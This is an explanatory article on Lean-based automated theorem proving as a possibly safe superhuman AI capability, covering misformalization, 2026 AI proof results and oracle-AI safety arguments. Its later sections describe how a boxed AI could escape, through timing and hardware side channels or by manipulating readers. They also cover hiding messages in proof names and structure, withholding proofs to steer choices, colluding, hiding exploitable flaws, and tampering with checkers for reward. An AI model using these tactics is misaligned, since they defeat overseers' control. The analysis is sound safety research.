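# Automated theorem proving as a candidate for safe superhuman AI capability

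## What does a machine-checked proof guarantee, and how good are AI systems at finding one?

Automated theorem proving is the use of computer programs to find proofs of mathematical statements. Some AI safety researchers argue that developers could safely make AI far better than any human in this one field, because a small program checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the system that found it. They expect such a system to prove theorems for AI safety research and to prove that software is free of certain faults. The whole argument depends on what the checking establishes.

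### Statement, proof and kernel

A proof assistant is software for writing definitions, statements and proofs as code and checking them mechanically. AI systems mostly use Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language. Microsoft developed Lean in the early 2010s to verify that software would work as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, and mathematicians soon adopted it. Their shared library of definitions and theorems is called Mathlib.

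Here is a complete Lean theorem, that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement, and everything after it is the proof. The statement is that if a and b are natural numbers, a is twice some k, and b is twice some m, then a + b is twice some n. The two `obtain` lines get k and m from the assumptions. The last line uses k + m as n, and `omega`, a built-in procedure for simple arithmetic, proves the remaining equation, 2k + 2m = 2(k + m).

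To check these lines, Lean expands them into a proof term, one long expression in which every step names the rule or earlier theorem behind it. A small core program called the kernel then goes through the term and accepts or rejects it. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, much like "whole number" or "list of words" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel's job therefore resembles a compiler's check that a value has its declared type. The kernel rejects a faulty term because it has the wrong type, whether a professor, `omega` or a language model produced it.

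Checking an existing proof takes little computation, because the kernel makes one pass over it and each step needs only a local test. Finding one can take far more. If a prover has 10 plausible moves at each point and the proof takes 50 moves, there are 10^50 sequences to search blindly. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. It follows that no computable formula bounds the length of the shortest proof in terms of the length of the statement. If one did, a program could decide whether a statement has a proof by trying every proof up to the bound.

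Lean's acceptance of a proof guarantees that the statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided the kernel is sound. However, Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so reviewers look for leftover uses of it. Quartz (2026) took a `sorry` count of zero in one OpenAI repository to mean that every step had passed verification. That is nearly right, but an author can also declare a new axiom that assumes the hard part, so a careful reviewer has Lean list the axioms on which the final theorem depends.

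The kernel itself could be wrong, and Lean has had bugs. Reviewers can reduce this risk by checking a proof with several independent programs, as they did for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture on the distribution of prime numbers, that Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released in November 2026. He had worked on the 17-million-line proof with Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks. A day after its release, the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative certified it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they ran the official kernel alongside several independently written checkers, two of which come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. They also worked from an inert export of the proof, so that malicious code in the source files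 could not interfere. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* adds that the central theorems depend only on the three standard axioms, and that a rebuild on an isolated machine exactly reproduced the exported proof file of about 61.5 billion bytes. Kernel bugs are no longer the main worry for a result of this importance, because an error would have to get past several unrelated programs at once.

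### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Checking a proof, even with many kernels, cannot establish that the formal statement matches what its author meant. Formalization, the rewriting of informal mathematics in a proof assistant's language, can introduce errors that are easy to miss, and two of Lean's conventions can cause such errors.

A function in Lean has to return a value for every input of the right type. No natural number is below 0, so Lean returns 0 for 3 − 5 when subtracting natural numbers. Mathlib likewise sets x / 0 = 0 for real numbers. Neither convention causes a contradiction, because theorems such as (x / y) · y = x explicitly require y to be nonzero. The conventions spare mathematicians tedious side work, but they change the meaning of formulas that look ordinary.

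The irrationality of √2 amounts to the claim that no positive whole numbers m and n satisfy m² − 2n² = 0. Lean nevertheless accepts this:

```lean
theorem oops : ∃ m n : ℕ, 0 < m ∧ 0 < n ∧ m ^ 2 - 2 * n ^ 2 = 0 :=
  ⟨1, 1, by norm_num⟩
```

With m = n = 1, the left side is 1 − 2, which is 0 in natural-number subtraction. This file therefore contains a valid machine-checked proof, even though its statement appears to say that √2 is rational. Replacing ℕ with ℤ (the integers) corrects the statement, making it false and unprovable.

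A theorem's assumptions can also contradict each other, in which case any conclusion follows from them. If a definition is wrong, every theorem that uses it is about something other than what was intended. These errors are more dangerous when a program searches for the proof, because it stops once it finds one, while a mathematician who found a one-line proof of a famous problem would suspect an error in the statement.

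People can check that a formal statement matches the intended theorem by reading it and the definitions it depends on, which is usually far less reading than the proof. When OpenAI published ten results with Lean proofs in August 2026, its repository listed twelve main formal statements. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) pointed out that anyone checking the translation had those twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

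### Training against the checker

The kernel's verdict is also a training signal. In reinforcement learning a developer lets a model attempt a task, scores the attempts and adjusts the model towards whatever scored well. For most tasks the scoring is the weak point, since human judges are slow and a model can learn to please them without doing the job. With Lean, the score is whether the proof passes. A typical training loop goes like this:

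1. The developer gathers statements. Few exist in Lean already, so a language model formalizes informal problems in bulk. Lean can confirm that each formal statement is well-formed, though not that it matches the original problem.
2. The prover receives a statement and writes many attempts at a proof, either whole or one step at a time, with Lean reporting what is left to prove.
3. Lean checks each attempt. A proof that passes without `sorry` or extra axioms earns a reward of 1, and anything else earns 0.
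4. The developer updates the model's parameters so that successful attempts become more probable.
5. The loop repeats, with harder statements as the prover improves.

In the simplest form of the update, for a statement x and an attempt y, the parameters θ move along

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[(r(x,y) - b(x))\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where π is the model's probability of writing y, r is the reward and b is the average reward over all attempts at x. Suppose 2 of 16 attempts succeed. The average is 0.125, so each success pushes the model towards itself with weight 0.875 and each failure pushes it away with weight 0.125. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers therefore need a steady supply of statements that the prover solves sometimes, and much of the craft lies in finding or generating them.

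In a July 2025 post on Lean's discussion forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Justin Asher described a shift in method. Earlier groups formalized many individual problems and trained on them with tree search, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero had learned Go. DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known prover of that kind. Newer groups were teaching large language models to write Lean. This is one forum member's summary, and OpenAI does not describe how it trained the model behind its autumn results in its account of them.

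Faulty formalizations do limited harm during training, because a mistranslated problem is still a well-defined exercise in logic and a proof of it is still valid. They do more harm when someone uses the finished prover on a question they care about, because a proof of the mistranslated version answers a different question.

### How good provers had become by late 2026

Progress over the year was fast. In early 2026, AI systems produced only a few valid solutions to a test set of research-level problems compiled by mathematicians, a result that Scientific American called lukewarm. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős posed in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The Fields medallist Tim Gowers called this "a milestone in AI mathematics" in a companion paper that OpenAI quotes. The ten August results came from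 Astra, then OpenAI's forthcoming model. According to Scientific American, experts who read them closely found that two of the most exciting used recent ideas from the literature without proper credit. Checking a proof in Lean doesn't reveal this kind of problem, because a valid proof can still use uncredited ideas.

By the end of November the main results had very different degrees of confirmation behind them.

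| Result | What Lean has accepted | What outside experts have done | What remains a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes breakdown under a force (September) | The final theorem | Mathematicians believe it; they are still working through the paper | The correctness of the paper's own argument |
| 372 families of results (October) | About 42% of the main results | Early corrections, little full review | The rest |
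| Kakeya conjecture in every dimension (October) | No Lean check in press reports of the announcement | Begun reading the released proof | The whole result |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (October) | A slightly weaker bound than the paper's, still sufficient | Organised a review | The paper's sharper bound |
| Existence of pure Yang–Mills theory (October) | The theorem, plus stronger tests | Five physicists confirmed the match; one critic disputes its significance | Related results on the physics of quarks and the Standard Model |
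| Valiant's conjecture (November) | The theorem | No human check of the proof at publication | That the formal statements capture the paper |
| Riemann Hypothesis (November) | The theorem | Certified the statement as well as the proof | Nothing about truth, though nobody yet understands the argument |

### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean code

The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of a fluid with velocity u, pressure p and viscosity ν under an outside force f:

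$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u = \nu\Delta u - \nabla p + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0.$$

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. One of them is whether a fluid flow that starts smoothly can break down. The official formulation lists four statements, and a proof of any one is enough. Under statements A and B, smooth solutions always exist when no force acts on the fluid. Under C and D, there is no smooth solution for some smooth starting flow and some smooth force. On 8 September OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force pushes a fluid at rest into a vortex that narrows and speeds up until its velocity becomes infinite in finite time, while its energy stays finite. The unforced case remains open, since A and C could both be true.

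About 10,000 agents, running on a model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, reached the proof 88 hours after the first agents started and used some 130 billion tokens (the word-fragments a model writes). OpenAI's staff steered the agents by giving different groups different versions of the problem, moving agents over from other problems after an easier related problem was solved, and passing insights between groups. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the Lean version. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* reports that OpenAI estimated the cost in the millions of dollars.

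Mathematicians believed the result but got little from the 166-page manuscript. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Much of the trust in such results rests on Lean. An OpenAI model settled one of Henry Yuen's favourite problems, which he had left open in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumed the proof correct because a Lean formalization supposedly existed, and said he would need time to digest the proof.

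On 6 October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge argued that a Lean certificate does not justify trust in the accompanying paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) begins with a toy case. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The team gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof, based on the wrong factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to translate that argument into Lean. The model returned a correct Lean proof with the right factors. Anyone who knew only that the translation had passed Lean's check would have concluded that the original proof was sound.

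They then compared OpenAI's paper with its code and found two clear mismatches. The first concerns Lemma 8.6, which bounds the solution φ of an equation Nφ = F on a two-dimensional torus, where N is differentiation along a fixed direction. The lemma in the code is weaker than the one in the paper, because it needs m + 5 derivatives of F to control m derivatives of φ, while the paper's needs only m + 4. Inverting N multiplies the Fourier coefficient at frequency k by at most a constant times 1 + |k|, so with four extra derivatives of F the terms still shrink like |k|⁻³, which is just fast enough for the sum over a two-dimensional grid to converge. The Lean proof uses a sum whose terms shrink like |k|⁻⁴, which requires one more derivative.

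The second mismatch is more fundamental. The paper's inequality (10.19) bounds a pressure term using only $B_R$, which measures the size of the difference between two solutions within a region of radius R. The bound in the code also involves $A_R$, which measures the gradient of that difference. The code also derives its bound differently, using a Sobolev inequality and estimates in $L^2$ where the paper works in $L^{3/2}$. The paper's bound does not follow from the code's, at least not by the obvious substitution.

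Bastounis and colleagues trace such mismatches to how the translation works. The AI starts with a faithful formal statement and an informal proof, then revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. This process checks that the code proves the statement, but not that it follows the informal argument. If the informal argument contains a mistake, the AI can finish only by finding a different proof. Translating the Lean proof back into English does not solve the problem, because someone would still have to compare the two arguments.

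Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true. They also prove that translating mathematical text faithfully is, in the worst case, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no program can decide. That result gives little idea of how often translations of ordinary papers are unfaithful. The two worked examples are better evidence of that.

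OpenAI responded that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). In the same article, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, so the two sides hardly disagree about the facts. The difference between the proofs doesn't matter to someone who only needs to know whether the theorem holds, but a mathematician who wants to reuse Lemma 8.6 with its four derivatives must verify the paper's argument by hand because there is no machine check of that lemma.

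### The claims of October and November

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, chosen from about 4,000 problems it had given an internal model, or roughly one family for every eleven problems. The Indian Express reported that nearly all came from one agent answering one prompt, and that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The September work used 10,000 agents. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version at that stage. The rest had only prose proofs, in which mistakes such as a sign error can go unnoticed.

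Three larger claims followed on 26 October. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, which grew out of a puzzle about turning a thin needle around while sweeping out as little area as possible. Mathematicians had already proved the conjecture in up to three dimensions, and OpenAI claimed a proof in all dimensions as a consequence of a broader result in harmonic analysis.

Another was a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The problem called 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a logical formula of a certain simple form. The hypothesis is that for some constant δ > 0 no algorithm can solve every case in fewer than about $2^{\delta n}$ steps, and hundreds of papers derive limits on other algorithms from it. OpenAI "subsequently verified" its refutation in Lean, as quoted in The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories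 in maths, computing, physics*. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* noted that the Lean version gives a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, a harmless instance of the pattern seen with Navier–Stokes. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who formulated the hypothesis, are organising the review with Ryan Williams of MIT. By 7 November Anthropic had also claimed a disproof, and *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the matter as undecided.

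Anthropic was more explicit than most about what its machine-checked proofs cover. In November it published an internal Claude model's proof of Valiant's 1979 conjecture that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications computes the permanent of a matrix (the determinant with every minus sign in its formula changed to a plus). According to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, Anthropic warned in the repository that "No human mathematician has checked the proof" and that Lean does not establish that the formal statements capture everything in the paper.

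The third October claim tested that last point. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, and another Millennium Prize Problem asks for a rigorous proof that the theory exists and has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved only existence. It gave the material to five physicists, including Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote the official problem description. In their statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) said they were checking whether the formal definitions and statements matched the standard ones. A week later they said they were satisfied. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, they published about a million lines of Lean but said of the 1,147-page informal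 proof that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first a little too weak to show that the constructed theory is Yang–Mills theory. The physicists had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. They wrote that for a problem like this, a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". They released the remaining material the same day, marked as unassessed.

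Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, thinks even the stronger version falls short. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, written after the first release of code, he quotes the official description, which excludes "weak-existence (compactness)" as a solution unless it comes with further properties of the theory. He argues that OpenAI proved exactly this kind of existence. He also rejects the claim about a completion of the Standard Model because the construction has no Higgs field. Edward Witten, the other author of the official description, still called the proof a "very important milestone". None of them disputes the kernel's check of the proof, but they disagree about what the accepted statement amounts to, which a proof assistant cannot settle.

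The work of human review seems to grow with what a statement presupposes, and hardly at all with the length of the proof. The Riemann Hypothesis took a day to certify and Yang–Mills about two weeks, although the Riemann proof is some seventeen times longer. Mathlib can state the Riemann Hypothesis in a single sentence, with a definition of the zeta function that many people had already used and inspected. Yang–Mills requires stating that a quantum field theory exists, which takes many new definitions, and a reader has to judge every one.

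On that measure, the hardest case of the year is the translation into Lean of the Stacks Project, an open reference work on algebraic geometry that Johan de Jong of Columbia began in 2005. The translation proved nothing new. In November the start-up Axiom Math announced that its AI agents had turned the work's roughly 7,654 pages into about 16 million lines of Lean, or some 2,000 lines a page. The agents worked in parallel under a loose hierarchy and found many of their tasks themselves, according to Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*. The library has no single main theorem to inspect. Its value lies in thousands of definitions and statements, each of which has to mean what the original means, and any errors in them will carry over into future proofs that use them.

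The material offers some protection against errors because later theorems depend on earlier definitions, so a wrong definition tends to make later theorems unprovable. But a definition can still be wrong in cases that no later theorem covers, and an agent that cannot prove a theorem as written may change the theorem. One of Axiom's own Lean experts guided the agents at first, and the evidence so far that the result is faithful to the material comes from the company's staff.

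## Why would a superhuman theorem prover be safer than other superhuman systems?

A kernel's acceptance makes a proof trustworthy, but it doesn't make the system that wrote the proof safe to run. The safety argument also needs some claims about the task itself. Its premises are:

1. People can check the output without trusting its author.
2. The task requires no knowledge of people or of the physical world.
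3. Success is a property of a text, whatever happens in the world outside it.
4. The task ends when the system finds a proof.

A system can satisfy one of these and fail the others, so each needs its own defence.

A theorem prover's output can be checked by a kernel, and a sound kernel accepts only valid proofs. Other AI outputs can pass inspection without being good. In an example from Kumar and Garrabrant's essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, a city asks a very capable AI to design its mass transit system. Engineers test the AI on invented cities, and its designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments. This is decent evidence that the designs are good if the AI learned about transit, but if it learned what engineers approve of, it may only have become good at passing inspection. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), mathematicians can already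 use AI-written lemmas in Lean without worrying about hallucinations.

Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that an AI that knows little about people does less damage when something goes wrong. To hide its activity or manipulate its operators, an AI needs to predict what they will overlook, which is much easier with a good model of human psychology. Knowing little about people also makes ordinary bugs less dangerous. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of the objective, a puzzle-solving system produces bad solutions, whereas a system with a detailed model of human values might pursue what people most dislike. Kumar and Garrabrant name theorem proving as a task that people can specify without reference to humans, but they caution that even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever set them. Mathlib's files, for instance, contain their authors' names and comments in English.

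The last two premises concern what the system has to gain. An AI that keeps a city's traffic moving does better if nobody switches it off, if it controls more of the roads, or if it tampers with the sensors that measure congestion. A theorem prover can't make an invalid proof valid by doing such things, and once the kernel has accepted a proof, the task is over and the system gains nothing by staying on. Extra computers would still help during the search, however, and a search for a proof that doesn't exist could go on forever. Designers therefore need to add a time limit that ends the task even if no proof is found.

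The results of 2026 mostly support the claim about checking. Claude, which worked on the Riemann Hypothesis with Levent Alpöge, is a general model that knows a great deal about people. Alpöge wrote in a note quoted by Mint, "Claude and I have had a great time together." The proof is valid regardless of that relationship. Whether a prover could be equally strong while remaining ignorant of people is a separate question.

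### The provability oracle

Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* describes an extreme case of a restricted AI. Arbital was a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard list of axioms for ordinary mathematics. The page is a dialogue in which Alice keeps adding restrictions to an AI and Bob keeps looking for ways a hostile superintelligence could get round them. Bob assumes the designers may have failed to give the AI the goals they intended.

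| Alice's restriction | Danger it removes | Bob's reply |
|---|---|---|
| The AI only answers questions | Direct action in the world | Its goals may still be wrong, and an answer could be the code for an AI that does act |
| It sits in a sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link | Control of robots or other equipment | Currents in its chips could affect the radio signal |
| It runs inside three layers of simulation and knows nothing about its hardware | Deliberate use of those physical side effects | It can manipulate the person who reads its answers |
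| Nobody tells it about humans | Ready-made knowledge of how to persuade them | It may deduce a lot from its own code |
| It answers in a few bits | Room for an argument or a hidden program | It can send information through the timing of its answer |
| The operators control the timing | Messages sent through delay | Nobody can trust even a short answer |
| It proves predetermined theorems, and a verifier outputs 0 or 1 before thermite destroys it | False answers, a choice of subject, and exposure to the proof | The complete system "might actually work" |

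Bob judges these restrictions by how much safety each one adds for the usefulness it gives up. He calls an AI that acts in the world a "genie". He says that if a question-answering AI were only 0.01% safer than a genie, it wouldn't be worth building, because a genie with the right goals could do far more to protect the world from other dangerous AIs.

The few-bit version fails for a different reason from the earlier ones. Alice proposes asking which of two policies would do more to get the world out of danger from AI. The answer takes only one bit, which can't contain a persuasive argument or a program. But people would act on the answer without being able to check it, so a hostile AI could name the policy more likely to bring another hostile AI to power.

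Alice's last design therefore replaces the AI's opinion with a proof. People choose the theorems beforehand and see only the verifier's 0 or 1. Alice doesn't explain the thermite, an extremely hot-burning metal mixture, but it is obviously meant to stop anyone from reading the proof or reusing a machine that has processed it. Bob accepts the safety case but objects that the box is now useless, because his colleagues rarely know in advance which theorem they need.

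One commenter on the page compared the box to a good SAT solver, a program that solves problems like 3-SAT. The two are nearly interchangeable, because the question of whether a theorem has a proof of at most a million symbols can be written as such a problem. Engineers routinely use SAT solvers to check chip designs, so the box is less exotic than it may seem.

### How much can the prover communicate?

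An output that can take M distinguishable forms carries at most log₂ M bits. If the only output is a pass or fail on one fixed theorem, reported at a fixed time, then M = 2 and the prover can send at most 1 bit. For 1,000 fixed theorems, there are 2^1000 possible patterns of passes and fails, so it can send at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about the length of a short text message.

This count holds only if the result is reported at a fixed time. Christiano (2010), in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, proposed giving an AI ten minutes to submit a proof, with a filter reporting the result only when the ten minutes were up. If the filter instead reported success immediately, an observer who noted the second it happened could distinguish 601 outcomes (600 possible moments of success, plus failure), so one theorem could carry log₂ 601, or about 9.2, bits.

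A returned library is larger by many orders of magnitude. Axiom's translation of the Stacks Project has about 16 million lines, which at 40 bytes a line is 640 million bytes, or roughly 5 billion bits. The Lean archive for the Riemann Hypothesis contains some 175,000 files and about 239 million bytes (1.9 billion bits), according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

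These figures are upper limits, since a proof must follow the rules of Lean and prove its theorem. But the model writing it still has many choices. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that an internal model had formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the model's agents proved about 30,300 theorems and used 29,500 of them in the final version. If the model had picked between two equally suitable names for each of those 29,500, the names alone could have carried 29,500 bits, enough for about 600 words of English. A script could remove any message in the names by replacing each one with a number, but the model would still have chosen the order of the theorems and the method of each proof, and those choices could also carry a message.

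A sound checker also prevents the prover from getting a false theorem accepted, but it can't prevent the prover from withholding a proof it has found. The result is then the same as if the theorem were false, unprovable from the axioms, or too hard. Suppose engineers draw up ten safe designs for a device and ask for a proof of each one's safety. A hostile prover could supply a proof only for the design it prefers, and so choose the engineers' design for them without ever giving them a false certificate.

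Christiano tried to use incentives to stop AIs from withholding proofs. He imagines the AIs as genies in bottles that want release more than anything else and fear destruction. The owner releases a genie if it supplies a valid proof and destroys it otherwise. A genie can't fake a proof, so its only dishonest option is to withhold one, and then it would be destroyed.

If that worked, the owner could recover an entire proof from pass/fail answers. The owner asks one genie for a proof of length 1, a new genie for a proof of length 2, and so on until one succeeds. The owner then asks for a proof of that length beginning with 0, or with 1 if that fails, and keeps adding digits to the required opening until the proof is complete. The result is the first proof in dictionary order among the shortest that the genies could find, so no genie chose it.

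Genies can break the scheme by staying silent. Suppose the shortest valid proofs are 010, 101 and 110. Honest genies lead the owner to 010. If the genies would rather have people read 110, the one asked for a proof beginning with 0 stays silent, and so does the one asked for a proof beginning with 10. The owner then ends up with 110, even though every proof that passes the check is valid.

Christiano had argued that no genie would sacrifice itself this way. Commenters replied that similar AIs could predict one another's reasoning and coordinate without communicating, and that control of the outside world might be worth more to them than release. He answered that some goals would rule this out, such as wanting a reward button pressed before a punishment button, but developers would need a reliable way to give an AI such a goal. He later added to the essay that "this scheme doesn't work at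 all."

Despite that failure, one idea in the essay still holds, which is that the length of an output matters less than the number of correct outputs the AI can choose from. A commenter on the essay described the danger as correct information with "all of its degrees of freedom besides correctness optimized against you". Some questions have only one correct answer. If someone asks for the prime factors of a 2,048-bit number in increasing order, and a filter checks them, the AI controls only one of the roughly 2,000 bits the user receives, because it can choose whether to answer but not which factors to give.

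Christiano used the same idea to shorten his scheme. He estimated that about 80 questions would extract a proof a trillion symbols long. Repeated halving finds the proof's length in about 40 questions, then takes about 40 more to find how many random constraints will rule out all but one of the possible proofs. The last genie sends the whole proof, which must be the only one that satisfies those constraints.

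*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a design called Scientist AI, which applies similar reasoning well beyond mathematics. The system would output only the best possible estimate of a conditional probability, which leaves it no freedom in choosing an answer. A filter can check prime factors by multiplying them together, but no comparably easy test establishes that a probability is the best estimate, so much of the safety has to come from training.

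### Verdicts, proofs and programs

A prover can return a verdict alone, a proof for people to read, or a program or other construction that comes with its proof, and each conveys more information than the one before.

A one-bit verdict on whether a statement is true can be valuable when people already know what to ask. Mathematicians have proved large parts of number theory on the condition that the generalized Riemann Hypothesis holds, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Confirming that hypothesis would make all of those results unconditional. So far, mathematicians have learned little beyond the verdict from the Riemann proof, and most people have learned only that one bit, although the archive had room for nearly two billion. Alpöge released only the Lean code because the machine-written draft ran to more than 250,000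 pages, and he warned that his own account of Claude's part in the argument "might make zero sense".

A readable proof can teach new methods. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, made major progress on the modularity conjecture, which other mathematicians then proved in full. But people have to read a proof to learn from it, and a superhuman prover could write the proof to influence them. Christiano gives the example of a valid proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that also encodes a threat.

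Prose adds a further risk because no kernel checks it. A list of passes and fails for the roughly 4,000 problems behind OpenAI's October release would have taken at most 500 bytes. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI instead published the manuscripts, along with abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families of results. Mathematicians may well learn more from those summaries than from the formal proofs, but they have to judge the summaries themselves.

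Programs are the most useful of the three outputs and the hardest to contain. In constructive logic, proving that something exists requires a way to build it, so a proof that every list has a sorted version contains a sorting procedure, which software can extract and run. *A List of things I might do with a Proof Oracle*, a forum post, points out that a user can also request an object directly, in the form "find X such that X has property Y". In early 2026 a general-purpose AI with no special training in theorem proving rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved the new code correct, according to a talk by Lean's chief architect (de Moura, 2026, *Lean*). Programs are hard to contain because they take effect when someone runs them, without having to persuade a reader, and because their author can choose any behavior the specification doesn't rule out.

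Safety falls along this scale for much the same reason that usefulness rises. People learn most from an output they couldn't have worked out beforehand, but that also makes it hard for them to notice the choices the system made in producing it. Questions with a single right answer, like the factoring problem, are the exception because they leave the system no choice of answer, but most requests for a proof or a program have many correct answers.

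Letting the system choose its own theorems widens the channel again, even behind a pass/fail filter. Picking one theorem from a list of a million sends about 20 bits, and a system that writes its own statements can send as many bits as the statements can hold. At the end of the Arbital dialogue, Alice suggests that the box could propose theorems, perhaps along with the design of a "tiling agent", an AI that can safely build successors with the same goals. Bob worries that the AI would hide a flaw in how the agent makes decisions, such as a weakness to blackmail, and later use it to take control. The design could have such a flaw even if the theorem attached to it is valid. A kernel can confirm that the theorem follows from the axioms, but people have to decide whether a design with that property is safe to build.

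The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem already had some of this freedom, since they worked largely unsupervised through tens of thousands of intermediate theorems. This freedom is harmless while people care only about the final statement, but it matters more once others reuse the library. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London has described such AI-written formalizations as "robust enough to be built upon".

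### Restricting knowledge, and hardening the checker

Evan Hubinger's 2020 "STEM AI" proposal relies mainly on keeping the system from learning about people. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools, which inspect a model's internal computation, to make sure it wasn't modeling anything else. The potential benefits are much larger than a theorem prover's, since the system could work on protein folding or nanotechnology.

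No kernel can check a design for a molecular machine, however, and whether the machine works depends on the physical world. Hubinger expected that the most capable STEM AIs would, in the limit, probably develop goals that conflict with human interests. He hoped that training could prevent this in practice, and that the absence of human models would make prevention easier. He also noted that a model that only ever considers scientific problems could still create another model without that limit. If ignorance of humans fails as a safeguard, a theorem prover behind a filter still has the checker and the narrow output, while STEM AI has only its transparency tools, which were at an early stage in 2020.

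*Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists controls for a question-answering AI that closely resemble Alice's, including physical isolation and yes/no answers. It adds the option of resetting the AI after every question, so that the AI can't spread an attempt at manipulation over many answers. The paper's own proposals, however, concern mathematical tools that a more general AI might use as components.

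Sarma and Hay's main example is computer algebra systems, which solve equations and integrals. Such a system may simplify (x − 1)²/(x − 1) = 0 to x − 1 = 0 and return x = 1, where the original expression is undefined. It may also give x^(n+1)/(n + 1) as the integral of x^n without excluding n = −1, for which the correct answer is ln x. A proof assistant that accepts these results without checking them inherits the errors, and Sarma and Hay warn that a superintelligent AI could exploit them deliberately. One remedy is to build the algebra system inside the proof assistant, which then has to prove every simplification. This would mean redoing much of the work that went into existing algebra software, which took many hundreds of person-years.

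Even a flawless checker does not control what the prover does during training and search. Developers reward a prover when a checking program reports success, and a system could produce that report without finding a proof, by exploiting a bug or altering the checker's files. Lean source files can run code, so the reviewers of the Riemann proof worked from an export that could not. In June 2026 the Lean project announced Comparator, a program that runs in a sandbox, exports each proof and checks it again independently. Such tools protect the result of the check, but they do not confine the prover, which may have access to a network and many computers while it searches. The four premises also do not establish what goal a trained system pursues, because they describe the task of proving theorems, and a system could have learned a different goal that earned the same reward.

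## Can an AI become superhuman at proofs without becoming capable at much else?

An AI prover's task ends when it finds a proof, but the abilities it used may work just as well on other tasks. Two AI safety researchers, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, debated this in writing in September 2021. Ngo thought that training on theorems could take an AI far past human level without giving it goals about the world. Yudkowsky thought that deep mathematics draws on much of the same machinery as planning and manipulating people. There was little to test either view on at the time, but several companies have since built strong AI provers in very different ways.

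### The red car and the blue car

Ngo's argument is based on what training rewards. Evolution rewarded human ancestors for surviving in a harsh environment and for gaining power over one another, and people still want power and make long plans to get it. Training an AI to prove theorems rewards neither. Ngo also argued that because genes can carry so little knowledge, each person has to relearn nearly everything their parents knew, which favoured brains that cope well with new tasks. A neural network keeps what it learned in training, so there is less pressure for it to develop that ability.

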